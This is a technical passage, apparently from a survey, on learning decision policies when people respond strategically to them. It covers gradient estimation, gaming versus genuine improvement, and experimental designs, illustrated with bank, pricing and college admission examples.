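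The most reliable source of information about the response is deliberate randomisation, in which the bank adds a small random amount to each applicant's approval chances and tells them the result before they respond. This can also give the gradient directly, without a response model. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that even a little noise was enough, but they had 200,000 examples and a simple linear effect. For the two-value bank, noise that shifts the gap by about 0.02 would estimate the slope of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.4 from a batch of 3,000. Thirty such batches would reduce the error to 0.08, and noise of 0.1 would give about the same precision from one batch. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also point out that regulation keeps lenders from assigning interest rates at random, and random approval chances might meet similar objections.

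Randomising individuals can also give the wrong answer when people influence each other. If the bank widens the gap for one applicant in a hundred, few of those applicants will know anyone else in the same position. If it widens the gap for everyone, people may copy friends who have already sold their stocks, which would make the response larger. Randomising whole towns or branches would capture some of this influence.

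Another option, suggested by Chen and colleagues, is to leave a random few applicants uninformed of the policy, to keep some people at every level of u. Because these applicants can't respond to a policy they don't know, their reports would also show how many people of each kind start at each level. For example, 20% of the uninformed young and 80% of the uninformed old would report 1. However, it would be difficult to keep them uninformed.

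### Coverage and extrapolation

Even a clean experiment shows how people respond only at the approval chances they faced. For each kind of applicant, the classifier needs records near the chances that the next policy would give them. The warm-up tends to collect records at the wrong chances, because the plain gradient narrows the gap and the best policy needs a wide one.

The bank can sometimes tell that a change will raise its earnings without extrapolating the response curve. Suppose it has tried only a = 0.2 and b = 0.9, when 85% reported 1 and it earned 0.77. If a wider gap between a and b never makes fewer people report 1, then at least 85% will do so when a = 0 and b = 1. The bank would then earn at least 0.85, so it can make the change without knowing the slope. If it had instead tried only approving everyone, when 50% reported 1 and it earned 0.6, the same argument would guarantee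 just 0.5, so that single data point would not justify the change.

Beyond such bounds, the bank has to move gradually. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recommend using a learned model for local updates, within a region around the deployed model where the analyst trusts it. In one of their experiments with 5,000 examples, the error and its variance both grew as the new model moved away from the old one. The bank would therefore limit how much anyone's approval chances can change in one round, then refit the classifier with the new reports. Chen and colleagues' algorithm never refits, so it moves to new policies without learning from the data they produce.

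But taking smaller steps to be cautious means using a worse policy for more rounds. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) describes a similar trade-off between changing data and learning from it. In its bounds, more aggressive interventions improve outcomes but make the model generalise less well.

### Checking the response model before relying on it

The usual check is to hold back some records at random and measure the classifier's loss on them, as Chen and colleagues do to decide when to stop training. This is a poor test of the response, because the held-back applicants faced the same policies as the rest. The model with a slope of 2.6 would pass, since it predicts 36% for the young and 88% for the old, which are exactly the rates in the held-back records.

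A better test is to hold out a whole policy. Before deploying a new policy, the bank records what share of each group it expects to report each value, then compares these predictions with the actual reports. If the bank fitted the model without age to the first row of the table and then gave everyone a gap of 0.3, it would find the following.

| Applicants | Share reporting 1 in the last round | Model's prediction | Actual share |
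|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 36% | 62% | 44% |
| Old | 88% | 62% | 86% |
| All | 62% | 62% | 65% |

The model's prediction for the total is nearly right, but its predictions for both groups are badly wrong, so the bank has to check the groups separately. Assuming that nobody would respond gives errors of 8 and 2 points, against 18 and 24 for the model. A response model should at least beat that assumption before the bank uses it to choose a policy.

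The new policy must differ enough from the old one for the test to be informative. With a slope of 0.5, widening the gap by 0.02 changes the share reporting 1 by one percentage point. The difference between two batches of 3,000 has a standard error of 1.2 points, so the test would not distinguish a perfect model from a useless one. A change of 0.1 in the gap moves the share by five points, which is easy to detect. The bank can limit the risk by trying the larger change on a random part of its applicants, though those applicants need to know which policy applies to them.

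Other checks need no new deployment:

- **Predict ζ from v.** If the fixed features predict the approval chances almost perfectly across all the rounds, the data can't separate the two effects, and adding v to the classifier won't help.
- **Compare the slopes with and without v.** A large difference suggests that starting points are related to v.
- **Look at the signs.** A model that predicts fewer reports of 1 when approval at 1 becomes more likely is probably confounded. This would catch the slope of −2.2, but not the 2.6.
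- **Refit from several random starts.** If the classifiers fit equally well but their slopes disagree, the data don't determine the response. Agreement proves less, since every refit can share the same bias.

All of these require a record of the policy in force when each applicant applied, because the bank can't reconstruct ζ from features, decisions and outcomes alone. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues urge deployers to log predictions for the same reason, and note that benchmark datasets seldom include them.

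## When a changed feature changes the outcome

A response model that passes these checks predicts how many applicants will report each value of u, but not what the applicants who changed their u will be worth as borrowers. The two-value bank example has so far assumed that an applicant who moves from u = 0 to u = 1 rises in worth from 0.2 to 1. That is plausible for someone who sells stocks and holds more cash. But an applicant who borrows money from a relative for a week to show a better balance also reports 1, and is no more likely to repay than before.

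Researchers call a response *improvement* if it makes the outcome better and *gaming* if it only changes the features. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) compares the average outcome after people respond to a rule with the average if they had not responded. The rule incentivises improvement if the difference is positive, and gaming otherwise. In the paper's example, a software company favours applicants with open-source contributions. If contributing makes people better engineers, the rule produces improvement. If good engineers merely tend to contribute more, applicants contribute more without becoming better engineers.

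*Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* (2023) points out that gaming in the strict sense, where no response can affect the outcome, requires that no reported feature directly or indirectly causes the outcome. But a rule based only on features that don't cause the outcome can still lead people to improve it. An exam score is a result of skill, not a cause of it, yet rewarding the score may lead people to study. In one of Miller and colleagues' examples, put in terms of exams, people can study or raise the score directly. If the easiest way to gain a point includes half a unit of study, average skill rises by 0.5. If the two efforts interfere with each other, people study less and skill falls.

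### The two-value bank with gaming

Suppose applicants respond as before, but those who move keep their original effect of 0.2. Let g be the gap b − a. Half of all applicants start at 1 and have an effect of 1, and a further g/2 move there and have an effect of 0.2. The average effect among those who report 1 is therefore (1 + 0.2g)/(1 + g), which falls as the gap widens. The forecasts below assume that the bank estimated τ while it approved everyone, when this average was 1.

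| Approval at 0 (a) | Approval at 1 (b) | Average effect at 1 | Forecast value | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.775 | 0.575 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The strategic policy gradient would move the bank from the first row to the last. Its response model would correctly predict that everyone ends up reporting 1, but the bank would earn 0.6, the same as when it approved everyone.

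In a result by Bong for pure gaming, the value of a yes-or-no policy equals its value on the original reports plus the original effects of everyone who gets in by changing their reports. Here that is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2, which again gives 0.6.

Gaming can even make it worth approving people at a loss. If each loan to someone who starts at 0 lost 0.2, and the bank refused everyone at 0, they would all move to 1 and get loans, and the bank would earn 0.4. With a = 0.5, half of them move and the others get a loan half the time, so only 75% of them get loans and the bank earns 0.425.

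### The third term

The two-term gradient left out any change in τ. Munro notes that when people respond, the treatment effect at a reported value depends on the treatment rule, and assumes that it varies smoothly. Writing it as τ(x; π_θ), the policy value is

V(θ) = Σ_x π_θ(x) · τ(x; π_θ) · p(x; π_θ),

and the product rule now gives three terms:

∇V = E[∇π_θ · τ + π_θ · τ · ∇log p + π_θ · ∇_θ τ(x; π_θ)].

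At a = b = 1, the derivative with respect to a had a direct term of +0.1 and a response term of −0.4. If the bank lowers a by 0.01 under gaming, movers make up about 1% of those reporting 1, and the average effect in that group drops from 1 to 0.992. The group is half the applicants, so this drop lowers the objective by 0.004 and cancels the 0.004 gain from the response term. The third term is therefore +0.4 and the total is +0.1. The plain gradient, which had the wrong sign under improvement, is exactly right at this policy.

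Most real responses probably lie between these two cases. If movers gain a fraction m of the 0.8 difference between the two groups, the total is 0.1 − 0.4m, so a small cut in a increases earnings only if m exceeds a quarter. Refusing everyone at 0 earns 0.6 + 0.4m, which is more than approving everyone earns for any positive m. A bank taking small steps could therefore keep approving everyone, the worse policy, even with all three terms correct.

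A bound can help when the bank can't estimate the third term. If the bank assumes that the average effect at 1 falls by at most L per unit of gap, the third term is at most 0.5L. The first two terms sum to −0.3, so the total stays negative as long as L is below 0.6. Pure gaming has a slope of 0.8, so the bound can't guarantee the sign if pure gaming is possible.

### When the third term is zero

Chen and colleagues assume that the third term is zero and restrict their method to genuine effort. They add that the division of features into fixed and manipulable is questionable when people cheat, because any feature might be faked. Their simulations are built to satisfy the assumption. In the loan test, the reported credit score makes up 60% of the repayment probability, so raising the score by 0.1 raises that probability by 0.06 for everyone. This favours the method, because some ways of raising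 a credit score do little for a person's ability to repay.

Genuine effort isn't sufficient either. Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Causal Strategic Classification*, separate the features that cause the outcome from those that only correlate with it, and allow for causes that the deployer can't see. They proved the following:

- **Only correlated features.** The outcome rate at a reported value is a weighted average of the original rates of everyone who ends up there. The rule determines who does, so the rate depends on the rule.
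- **Only causal features, unrelated to the unseen causes.** The outcome rate at each value is the same under every rule. A rule changes only how many people report each value.
- **Any mixture.** The second result holds only up to an extra weight that depends on the rule.

The condition about unseen causes is easy to violate. People who hold a lot of cash may also budget carefully, which helps them repay. An applicant who sells stocks gains the cash but not the budgeting habit. If cash and budgeting each account for half of the 0.8 difference, a mover is worth 0.6, and refusing everyone at 0 earns 0.8 instead of 1.0, although every applicant made a real effort. For evaluating a policy from old data, Vo and colleagues assume that the unseen influences on outcomes are pure noise, and note that if these were related to people's features, the usual assumptions could fail once people respond.

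*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) assumes a fixed outcome law, which rules out the third term. The probability of a good outcome is a non-decreasing function of one weighted sum of the features, and people who change their features take on the probability that goes with their new ones. The goal is a linear classifier that predicts outcomes accurately after people respond to it.

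They proved that if the law is known, the amount of data needed to learn such a classifier grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. If the deployer estimates the law, the error bound gains a term proportional to the estimate's largest error over all feature values people could report, including values absent from the original data. With a single feature, the best cutoff lies between the best one when nobody responds and the best one when everybody games. They also proved that a classifier designed for pure gaming is at least as accurate in this setting as the best one designed for people who don't respond, so they recommend it when the law is too hard to learn.

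On US income data, their method had an error of 6.4%, against 19.5% for a classifier that assumed gaming and 40.6% for one that ignored people's response. It had the lowest error on four of five datasets. The outcomes after people changed their features were simulated under the assumed law, so the tests don't show whether real outcomes follow it.

### Why old records can't settle the question

While the bank approves everyone, nobody has a reason to move. Its records show the same returns, 0.2 at u = 0 and 1 at u = 1, whether moving would be improvement or gaming. A more flexible model of τ would be fitted to the same two numbers, so it would not help distinguish the two cases.

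Miller and colleagues proved that a general procedure for designing rules that incentivise improvement could also be used to find the direction of cause and effect. The procedure takes the data and people's costs, and either returns such a rule or reports that none exists. Suppose we know which variables directly affect one another but not in which direction. For each connected pair A and B, we use the procedure to look for a rule that improves B when people can change only A. If A causes B, such a rule exists. If B causes A, changing A does nothing to B, and the procedure must report failure. Running it once per pair therefore gives every direction, which observational data alone generally can't. They proved the same for constructing a cost function in which actions that improve the outcome more also cost more, a common assumption in earlier work.

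The proof assumes that some change in each cause raises its effect on average, which holds in a broad class of models with additive noise. Miller and colleagues stress that these are not hardness results. A deployer who can run experiments can find the causal directions, and each new policy is a kind of experiment.

### Reading the term from successive policies

Suppose the bank first approves everyone and then lowers a to 0.7. The share reporting 1 rises from 50% to 65%. If movers improve, the average return on loans at 1 stays at 1.00, and if they game, it falls to 0.815. In the gaming case, the total return from people reporting 1 rises from 0.50 to 0.53 per applicant. Movers are 15% of applicants and added 0.03, or 0.2 each, so the bank can calculate the average return on movers without knowing who moved.

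The same idea gives a gradient. At each value of u, the response term and the third term add up to π times the slope of p · τ, the total return available per applicant from people reporting that value. The bank can fit this total as a function of the evaluation vector ζ and differentiate it. Alternatively, it can add ζ to the inputs of its estimate τ̂, which must then be smooth in ζ. This rules out the decision trees used in Chen and colleagues' loan test.

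The policies have to differ enough for this to work. If returns on individual loans have a standard deviation of 1, a batch of 3,000 applicants under each policy gives a standard error of about 0.035 for the change in the average return at 1. The drop of 0.185 is easy to detect, but a gap of 0.02 between the policies would produce a drop of 0.016, which is smaller than the standard error. The bank also has to wait for the loans to mature, and a recession between the two rounds would look like gaming.

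Re-estimating τ̂ after each round is not enough. Under gaming, the bank's forecast at a = 0 would fall to the correct 0.6. But at a = 0.5, even with the correct current τ, the two-term derivative is −0.27, while the true derivative is zero, so the bank would keep lowering a.

Horowitz and Rosenfeld's algorithm uses outcomes from successive rules in a different way. It starts from original, unaltered data and a known cost function, and needs to be told which features are causal. Each round runs as follows:

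1. Fit a model of the outcome, using the correlated features as a stand-in for the unseen causes.
2. Train and deploy a classifier that anticipates both how people move and how their outcomes change.
3. Collect the new reports and outcomes. Replace each altered correlated feature with an estimate of its original value, averaged over the places the person could have come from.
4. Refit the outcome model on all the data so far.

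An optional *exploration* term favours classifiers that push people towards rarely seen feature values, where new data would improve the outcome model most. The table gives accuracy on two datasets, with simulated responses and outcomes.

| Method | Card fraud | Spam |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the response | 66.7% | 75.4% |
| Retrains on each round's data | 75.8% | 77.2% |
| Anticipates movement, assumes fixed outcomes | 78.4% | 84.0% |
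| Anticipates movement and changed outcomes | 86.6% | 92.4% |
| The same, with exploration | 87.8% | 92.7% |

In the spam test, Horowitz and Rosenfeld altered one feature so that raising it helps within the range of the original data and hurts beyond it. The method in the third row predicted an accuracy of 91.2% because it didn't account for the 7.2% of users who had moved into the harmful range. The gains on card fraud left users worse off. Their average benefit minus cost was −0.65 with exploration, compared with +0.25 when the classifier didn't account for their response.

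When all movement is gaming, a simpler remedy is to raise the cutoff by the distance people can move. Bong proved that if everyone has the same costs, and effects are linear in the features, this treats exactly the people who benefit. If someone starts below the cutoff, the gap between their starting point and the cutoff is a lower bound on that distance if they get in and an upper bound if they don't. In simulations that estimated both the effects and the distance, the correction reduced the loss relative to the ideal from 0.128 to 0.012. But noisy responses make the bounds less reliable, and the deployer has to know where people started. The bank in the two-value example can't use this remedy because there is no value above 1.

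### Estimating the treatment effect

Even a fixed τ is hard to estimate, because the deployer sees each person's outcome only under the treatment they got. A lender at least knows that it earns nothing when it refuses a loan, but a shop giving out coupons doesn't see what the recipients would have bought without one or what the others would have bought with one.

Randomised policies make τ(x) easier to estimate. If a shop gives the coupon to a random 80% of customers who report x, those who get it and those who don't are alike on average, so the difference in their average spending estimates τ(x). Under a hard cutoff, everyone at x gets the same treatment, so the estimate there has to come from customers with other features. To combine customers who faced different probabilities, the shop can divide each person's spending by the probability of the treatment they got, make the result negative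 for untreated customers, and average over everyone. With an 80% chance of a coupon, a customer who spends 10 with it counts as +12.5, and one who spends 10 without it counts as −50. The estimate is right on average, but it becomes very noisy as the probabilities approach 0 or 1. Vo and colleagues estimate policy value with a *doubly robust* estimator, which combines such weights with a regression and can tolerate errors in one of the two.

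Data from one policy may also provide little information about another. At a = 0.02 and b = 0.9, only 6% of the two-value bank's applicants report 0. In a batch of 3,000, the bank lends to about four of them, too few to detect a change in their value. In Chen and colleagues' convergence theorem, the penalty for such errors grows as the rarest report becomes rarer.

In their loan test, Chen and colleagues approved 90% of applicants regardless of features, estimated τ, and then approved everyone whose estimated τ was positive. This earned about 129,000 on their scale, while the same rule with the true τ earned between 171,000 and 174,000. A constant approval rate gives applicants no reason to change their scores, so the data probably contained few of the combinations of score and fixed features that the cutoff rule later produced. A better design would vary the chance of approval by score during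 data collection and still lend to a few people at every score.

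## Estimating the gradient by varying the deployed policy

A deployer can also find the gradient without a model of how people respond. It can change the policy slightly, measure how the reports or its earnings change, and estimate the gradient from the difference. The main drawback is the number of policies it has to try on real people.

### Performative gradient descent

Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, proposed a method called *performative gradient descent*. It assumes that the data always follow a known type of distribution, and that the policy affects only some of its parameters. For example, customers' demand for a product might always be normally distributed with the same spread, while its average falls as the price rises. Write f(θ) for the parameters that change. The deployer doesn't know the function f, but it can estimate the current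 value from each batch, here by taking the average. The method works as follows:

1. For the first H rounds, take steps with the plain policy gradient, and record θ and the estimate of f each time.
2. In each later round, deploy the current policy, estimate f from the new batch and compute the direct term.
3. Subtract the current θ and f from those of the last H rounds, and fit a linear relationship between the two sets of differences by least squares. Its slope estimates df/dθ.
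4. Multiply this slope by the derivative of log p with respect to f, which the deployer can calculate because it knows the type of distribution. This gives ∇log p, and the response term follows in the score-function form.
5. Take a step along the sum of the two terms.

Suppose average demand is 6.55 − 1.5 × price, but the seller doesn't know this formula. The seller has charged 3.0 and then 3.2, and seen average demands of 2.05 and 1.75, so the estimated slope is −0.3/0.2 = −1.5. At a price of 3.2, the direct term is the current demand, 1.75, and the response term is the price times the estimated slope, 3.2 × (−1.5) = −4.8. The estimated gradient of revenue is their sum, −3.05, so the seller should lower the price. Following the plain gradient, which includes only the direct term, would raise it.

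The relationship in step 3 has a separate slope for every entry of θ, so Izzo and colleagues require H to be at least the number of parameters. For the smaller network that Chen and colleagues tested, that means 1,351 rounds before the first full step. At one new policy a week, the warm-up would take 26 years. The learned response model needed 30 rounds. With fewer rounds than parameters, the least-squares fit assigns a slope of zero to every direction the deployer hasn't tried, so the response term is missing in those directions.

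Even with enough rounds, the policies may not vary enough, because they follow a single path. If the two-value bank starts at a = 0.2 and b = 0.9, the first plain gradient steps raise b about 28 times as much as a. Two past rounds are the required number for two parameters, but the estimated effect of a would be mostly noise unless the bank added some random variation during the warm-up.

The method suits a seller with a few prices. If every customer sees the same price, a learned classifier no longer benefits from varied records within a round, and a method based on the known type of distribution uses the data better. The seller also doesn't have to divide demand into levels.

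### The error floor

Izzo and colleagues analysed a policy with one parameter and normally distributed data, with a convex loss and a slope estimated from the current and previous rounds only. Suppose each estimate of f is wrong by at most δ. If η is the learning rate and the gradient estimates have sizes between g and G, each step moves θ by between ηg and ηG. The error in the estimated slope is then at most

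2δ/(gη) + MGη/2,

where M limits how sharply f curves. The first part is the noise in f divided by the distance between the two policies. The second part arises because f may curve between them, and it grows with the distance.

In the pricing example, suppose 500 customers arrive per round and individual demand has a standard deviation of 1. If the two prices differ by 0.2, the standard error of the slope is about 0.3. If they differ by 0.02, it is about 3, which is twice the slope.

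This matters most near the best policy, where the gradient is small and the steps become short. The theorem therefore assumes that the deployer stops once the gradient estimate falls below g. With g proportional to δ^(1/5), the smallest squared gradient reached in T rounds is at most on the order of √(1/T + δ^(4/5)). After about δ^(−4/5) rounds, further rounds barely improve this bound, which levels off at a gradient of about δ^(1/5). Since δ shrinks like 1/√n with n customers per round, halving that gradient requires δ to be 32 times smaller, which takes about 1,000 times as many customers per round.

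If the errors in f are random and average out, the deployer can reduce them by using more past rounds. But older policies are further from the current one, so the curvature error grows. Izzo and colleagues give a value of H that balances the two errors. The bound on the squared gradient then shrinks as T^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as many rounds. These are worst-case bounds, and the method did much better in their simulations.

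### Pricing and spam

The pricing test had five products, 500 simulated customers per round and an average demand that fell by 1.5 for each unit of price. The method first took 14 rounds of plain gradient steps, then converged to the best prices, about 2.2 each. The plain gradient converged to prices twice as high, where average demand is zero and so expected revenue is zero, compared with about 36 at the best prices. Izzo and colleagues report that full retraining stayed at the maximum price of 5, which is odd because, with the constants they list, average demand at 5 is negative and retraining should jump back to a price of 0.

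In the spam test, a filter scored emails on a single feature. Spammers shifted that feature further as the filter put more weight on it, and ordinary senders did not respond. The full gradient gave a loss about 9% lower than the plain gradient. The filter had two parameters, but the method could start from a single step along the plain gradient because the researchers had built in which parameter the spammers responded to and the fact that ordinary senders would not respond, both of which a real email provider would have to find out.

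The method's gain depends on how far the stable policy is from the best one. In a third test, on a regression where the two were far apart, the full gradient reduced the loss by more than a factor of ten. All the simulated data followed the assumed type of distribution, so the tests don't show what happens when that assumption is wrong.

### Giving each person a slightly different rule

Performative gradient descent is slow because everyone in a round faces the same θ. Munro proposed changing the rule a little for each person instead, so that one batch contains many small experiments:

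1. For each person, toss a coin for every entry of θ, and add or subtract a small amount h accordingly.
2. Tell the person their own version of the rule, let them respond, and treat them by that version.
3. Record what the deployer earns from each person.
4. Regress the earnings on the changes to θ. The coefficients estimate the gradient.
5. Take a step along the estimate, using steps that shrink over time.

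Each step takes one round, regardless of the number of parameters. Suppose the two-value bank is at a = 0.5 and b = 0.8 and varies only a. It tells half the applicants that a is 0.4 and the other half that it is 0.6. It earns an average of 0.584 from the first group and 0.528 from the second. Dividing the difference of −0.056 by 0.2 gives −0.28, the true derivative.

The bank used no response model and no estimate of τ. Because it measures its actual earnings, the comparison also includes any change in what movers are worth. In the gaming version of the example, the two-term gradient at a = 0.5 and b = 1 was −0.27, although the true derivative was zero. Under Munro's method, the bank would earn 0.576 both from applicants told a = 0.4 and from those told a = 0.6, and would correctly leave a unchanged.

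Randomising the decisions alone isn't enough, because people respond to the rule itself. In one of Munro's examples, a seller who sets each customer's price from their browsing history has to vary how strongly the price depends on that history.

Munro's method gives a noisier estimate than the score-function method. If returns on individual loans have a standard deviation of 1, a batch of 3,000 applicants with an h of 0.1 gives a standard error of about 0.17 for the derivative with respect to a. The score-function estimate from the same batch has a standard error of about 0.008 if the response model and τ are correct, so Munro's method would need more than 400 times as many applicants to be as precise. Munro's method is the better choice when the bank can't trust its response model, for example because of the confounded slopes that gave the bank a derivative of +1.80 instead of −0.48.

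More parameters make the noise worse, since every entry of θ has its own error. A bank could reduce this by varying the approval chances directly:

- Add a random amount of plus or minus h to each entry of an applicant's evaluation vector ζ, and tell the applicant the result.
- Multiply the earnings from that applicant by the signs of the changes, and divide by h. This is a noisy estimate of how the earnings depend on ζ.
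- Multiply by the derivative of ζ with respect to θ, which the bank knows exactly, and average over the batch.

With five levels of u and 1,351 parameters, the total noise is about 16 times smaller than if the bank varied θ enough to disturb the approval chances by the same amount. Like the learned response model, this method assumes that applicants care only about their own approval chances, but it doesn't need a classifier.

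Munro proved that the gradient estimate converges to the true gradient as the batch grows, provided that h shrinks more slowly than 1/√n. If V is also strongly concave (curving downwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount), then for very large batches the squared distance from the best rule is at most proportional to 1/T. This bound doesn't apply to the two-value bank, because its V curves upwards in a.

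In a simulated test, a platform predicted the quality of posts from click rates that the people posting could inflate. With 1,000 people in each of 1,000 rounds, Munro's method had an average squared error of 1.1180, against 1.1176 for the best possible rule. Repeated retraining was barely worse, at 1.1261, while a rule that ignored people's response had an error of 1.7448. In a second simulation, a seller based prices on browsing history. Over 500 rounds, Munro's method earned an average revenue 0.25 below the best possible, compared with 24.45 below for retraining and 48.21 below when the seller ignored the response.

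Munro also tried one step of the method on real people, recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. A survey first asked them for their income and age. The next page asked about education and car ownership and, for some groups, offered a bonus that rose with the income predicted from their answers. People in those groups could earn more by claiming a degree or a car.

The original prediction rule came from 100 people who weren't offered a bonus. Munro then gave another 400 people slightly different versions of the rule and estimated the gradient from their answers. After one step, the weight on owning a car fell from 17.9 to 9.0, and the weight on age, which nobody had a reason to misreport, rose slightly. The weight on education also rose, from 3.7 to 4.0, although education was as easy to lie about as car ownership. On new groups of 400 people who were offered a bonus,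 the updated rule had a lower error than the original. This is encouraging, but it is the result of a single step, and Munro gives no standard errors for the gradient.

### When places are limited

Unlike the bank, which can approve any number of people, a college has a fixed number of places. If it gives test scores more weight, students prepare more for tests, their scores rise, and so does the cutoff for admission. In Sahoo and Wager's model of this case, the college scores each applicant by a weighted sum of features, βᵀx, and admits the highest-scoring applicants, up to a fixed share. Each year's students know the weights β and the previous year's cutoff, and respond to both.

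Write V(β, s, r) for the college's value when students respond to a cutoff s and the college then applies a cutoff r. If the same weights stay in force, the cutoff can settle at a level s(β) that reproduces itself from year to year, so that s and r are equal. The college wants the weights with the highest value at that level. The gradient is

dV/dβ = ∂V/∂β + (∂V/∂s + ∂V/∂r) · ∂s/∂β.

The first part, the *model gradient*, is the effect of changing the weights while the cutoff stays fixed, including students' responses to the new weights. The second part, the *equilibrium gradient*, is the effect of the cutoff moving, which changes both whom the college admits and the effort students make.

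When the weights change, the cutoff has to move so that the number of students admitted still matches the number of places. Suppose a change in the weights would lift an extra 2% of applicants above the old cutoff. Raising the cutoff by one point pushes 4% of applicants below it, but also makes students work harder, which brings 1% back above it. Each point therefore removes a net 3%, so the cutoff has to rise by two thirds of a point. In general, ∂s/∂β is the change in the share above the old cutoff per unit of β, divided by the density of scores at the cutoff minus the share that comes back per point.

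If a college used Munro's method and changed only the weights, it would get the model gradient. The random changes average out, so they leave the overall cutoff where it was, and the college never sees the effect of moving it. Sahoo and Wager solve this by varying each student's cutoff as well. They tell each student a slightly different set of weights, and tell them that the college will add or subtract a small number of points from their score. The college then estimates four slopes by regression:

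- outcomes on the changes in weights, which gives the model gradient
- outcomes on the changes in cutoff, which gives ∂V/∂s + ∂V/∂r
- whether the student scores above the common cutoff, on the changes in weights
- whether the student scores above the common cutoff, on the changes in cutoff

The last two slopes, together with a count of the students near the cutoff, give ∂s/∂β. Sahoo and Wager proved that the resulting gradient converges to the true one as the number of students grows, if there are finitely many types of student and enough randomness in the scores. The variance of that randomness has to be twice the variance that makes each student's best response smooth, so that the cutoff converges.

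Each step therefore takes several years. The college has to keep the same weights while the cutoff settles, then run the experiment on one year's students, before it can change the weights.

A simulation shows why weights that ignore the response can be poor. Half the students are strong, and the other half are weaker but can raise the first of two scores with very little effort. The college values the first score as it was before any effort. If it learns its weights from a randomised trial, where nobody has a reason to make an effort, it puts the weight on the first score, and only 35% of the applicants above the cutoff are strong. The best weights are mostly on the second score, which is hard for everyone to raise, and they increase that share to 69%.

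For a larger test, Sahoo and Wager used records of 14,915 American students from a survey that began in 1988. The features were four test scores and five average grades, and the college admitted 30% of applicants. In the simulation, students could raise their test scores easily. Raising grades was harder, but less so for students from families of higher socioeconomic status. The table gives the value of the college's policy for three possible goals.

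| Goal | Ignoring the response | Model gradient only | Both gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months enrolled in further education | 4.02 | 5.10 | 5.95 |
| Test scores before any extra effort | 2.68 | 2.65 | 2.77 |
| Lower socioeconomic status | 1.63 | 1.71 | 2.71 |

The equilibrium gradient made a large difference for the first and third goals and little for the second. It also added little in a separate simulation with ten features, where the value was 6.15 with both gradients and 6.12 with the model gradient alone. The policies also need checking, because the best weights for the third goal were negative on all five grades, so the college would be rewarding students for worse grades.

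In the first of these tests, the two gradients often had opposite signs and their sum was much smaller than either. A small relative error in one of them can therefore reverse the direction of the step. This may be why the simulations used a million students per round, far more than any college has.

A response model trained on approval chances would miss the same effect that Munro's method misses, unless the college also modelled how the cutoff moves. When places are scarce, varying the cutoff therefore provides information that a better classifier can't.

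### Treating the value as a black box

The simplest approach uses nothing except the deployer's earnings under different policies. Choose a random direction v in the space of parameters, deploy θ + μv and θ − μv to separate groups, and compare the average earnings F. With d parameters and a v of length 1, the *two-point estimator* of the gradient is

d · [F(θ + μv) − F(θ − μv)]/(2μ) · v.

The deployer can average this estimate over several directions. The two policies are applied to different people, so a small μ makes the estimate noisy. In ordinary machine learning, the deployer could evaluate both policies on the same data, which would cancel most of the noise and allow a tiny μ. For the two-value bank at a = 0.5 and b = 0.8, with 3,000 applicants under each policy, the estimated derivative for a has a standard error of about 0.13 when μ = 0.1 and 1.3 when μ = 0.01. But with a large μ,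 the deployer estimates the average slope over a wide region instead of the slope at θ.

Hikima and Takeda (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Gradient Estimators under Decision-Dependent Noise*, compared choices of direction. They asked how many observations a deployer needs to find a policy where the expected size of the gradient is at most ε. Such a policy may be only a local optimum. The table shows how this number grows with d and ε, ignoring constants. The last column applies if the second derivatives of the value also change smoothly.

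| Directions | Observations needed | With a smoother objective |
|---|---|---|
| One random Gaussian direction per step (earlier work) | d⁴ε⁻⁶ | not given |
| One parameter at a time | d³ε⁻⁶ | d^(5/2)ε⁻⁵ |
| Many directions of random signs | d³ε⁻⁶ | d^(5/2)ε⁻⁵ |
| Many directions, Gaussian or uniform on a sphere | d²ε⁻⁶ | d²ε⁻⁵ |

With the best choice, doubling the number of parameters takes four times as many observations. Halving ε takes 64 times as many. A smoother objective lowers this to 32 times, because the deployer can use a larger μ, proportional to √ε instead of ε, which reduces the noise. Hikima and Takeda give a figure of ℓ²d^(3/2)ε⁻⁴ for performative gradient descent, where ℓ is the largest possible loss. That is lower, but the method relies on the assumed type of distribution and leaves an error that more rounds don't remove.

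The comparison also applies to the methods of Munro and of Sahoo and Wager, which vary the rule for each person, using random signs to change its parameters. The bound for random signs grows like d³. Gaussian changes would be just as easy to make and have a better bound, though both bounds are upper limits and the real difference may be smaller. In simulations of pricing several products and of strategic classification, Hikima and Takeda found that Gaussian directions and directions drawn from a sphere performed best, as their analysis predicts.

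These figures count people, but a deployer may care more about the number of policies. The d²ε⁻⁶ result uses about d²ε⁻⁴ random directions per step, with two policies in each direction and one person facing each policy. For a seller with five prices and ε = 0.1, that is 250,000 directions, or 500,000 price lists. Changing one price at a time takes only 10 price lists per step, each shown to 250,000 customers, so it uses five times as many people but 50,000 times fewer policies. Random directions suit a website that can show everyone a different price, while changing one price at a time is better for a shop that has to print its prices.

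Neither is practical for a neural network. With 1,351 parameters and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 18 billion directions per step. If the deployer uses a single direction per step instead, the estimate is poor because a random direction in 1,351 dimensions is almost at right angles to the gradient. Even without noise, the expected squared error is then 1,350 times the squared size of the gradient, so the deployer would have to take a very large number of very short steps.

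The black-box approach is better than a learned response model when the policy has very few parameters and people influence each other. A bank with a single approval threshold could vary it between towns, and the resulting differences in earnings would include the effect of neighbours copying each other.

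## What the convergence theorems prove

Chen and colleagues proved a convergence theorem for the strategic policy gradient, which differentiates a learned response model. The theorem bounds the size of the true gradient of V. At best, then, it shows that a bank following the estimated gradient for many rounds reaches a *critical point*, a policy at which the true gradient is zero. It does not show how much that policy earns.

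### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem covers the rounds after the warm-up, when the bank takes steps of a fixed size η along the estimated gradient. It assumes the following:

- **Smooth responses.** The true response p(u given ζ) and the fitted model q(u given ζ) belong to the same *reproducing kernel Hilbert space*, a family of smooth functions built from a measure of similarity between inputs. Every function in the family has a *norm*, and rougher functions have larger norms.
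- **No rare reports.** Both p and q are at least ι for every u and every ζ.
- **Limited slopes and effects.** The slope of p in ζ is at most G_p, the slope of π in θ is at most G_π, and τ lies between −B_τ and B_τ.
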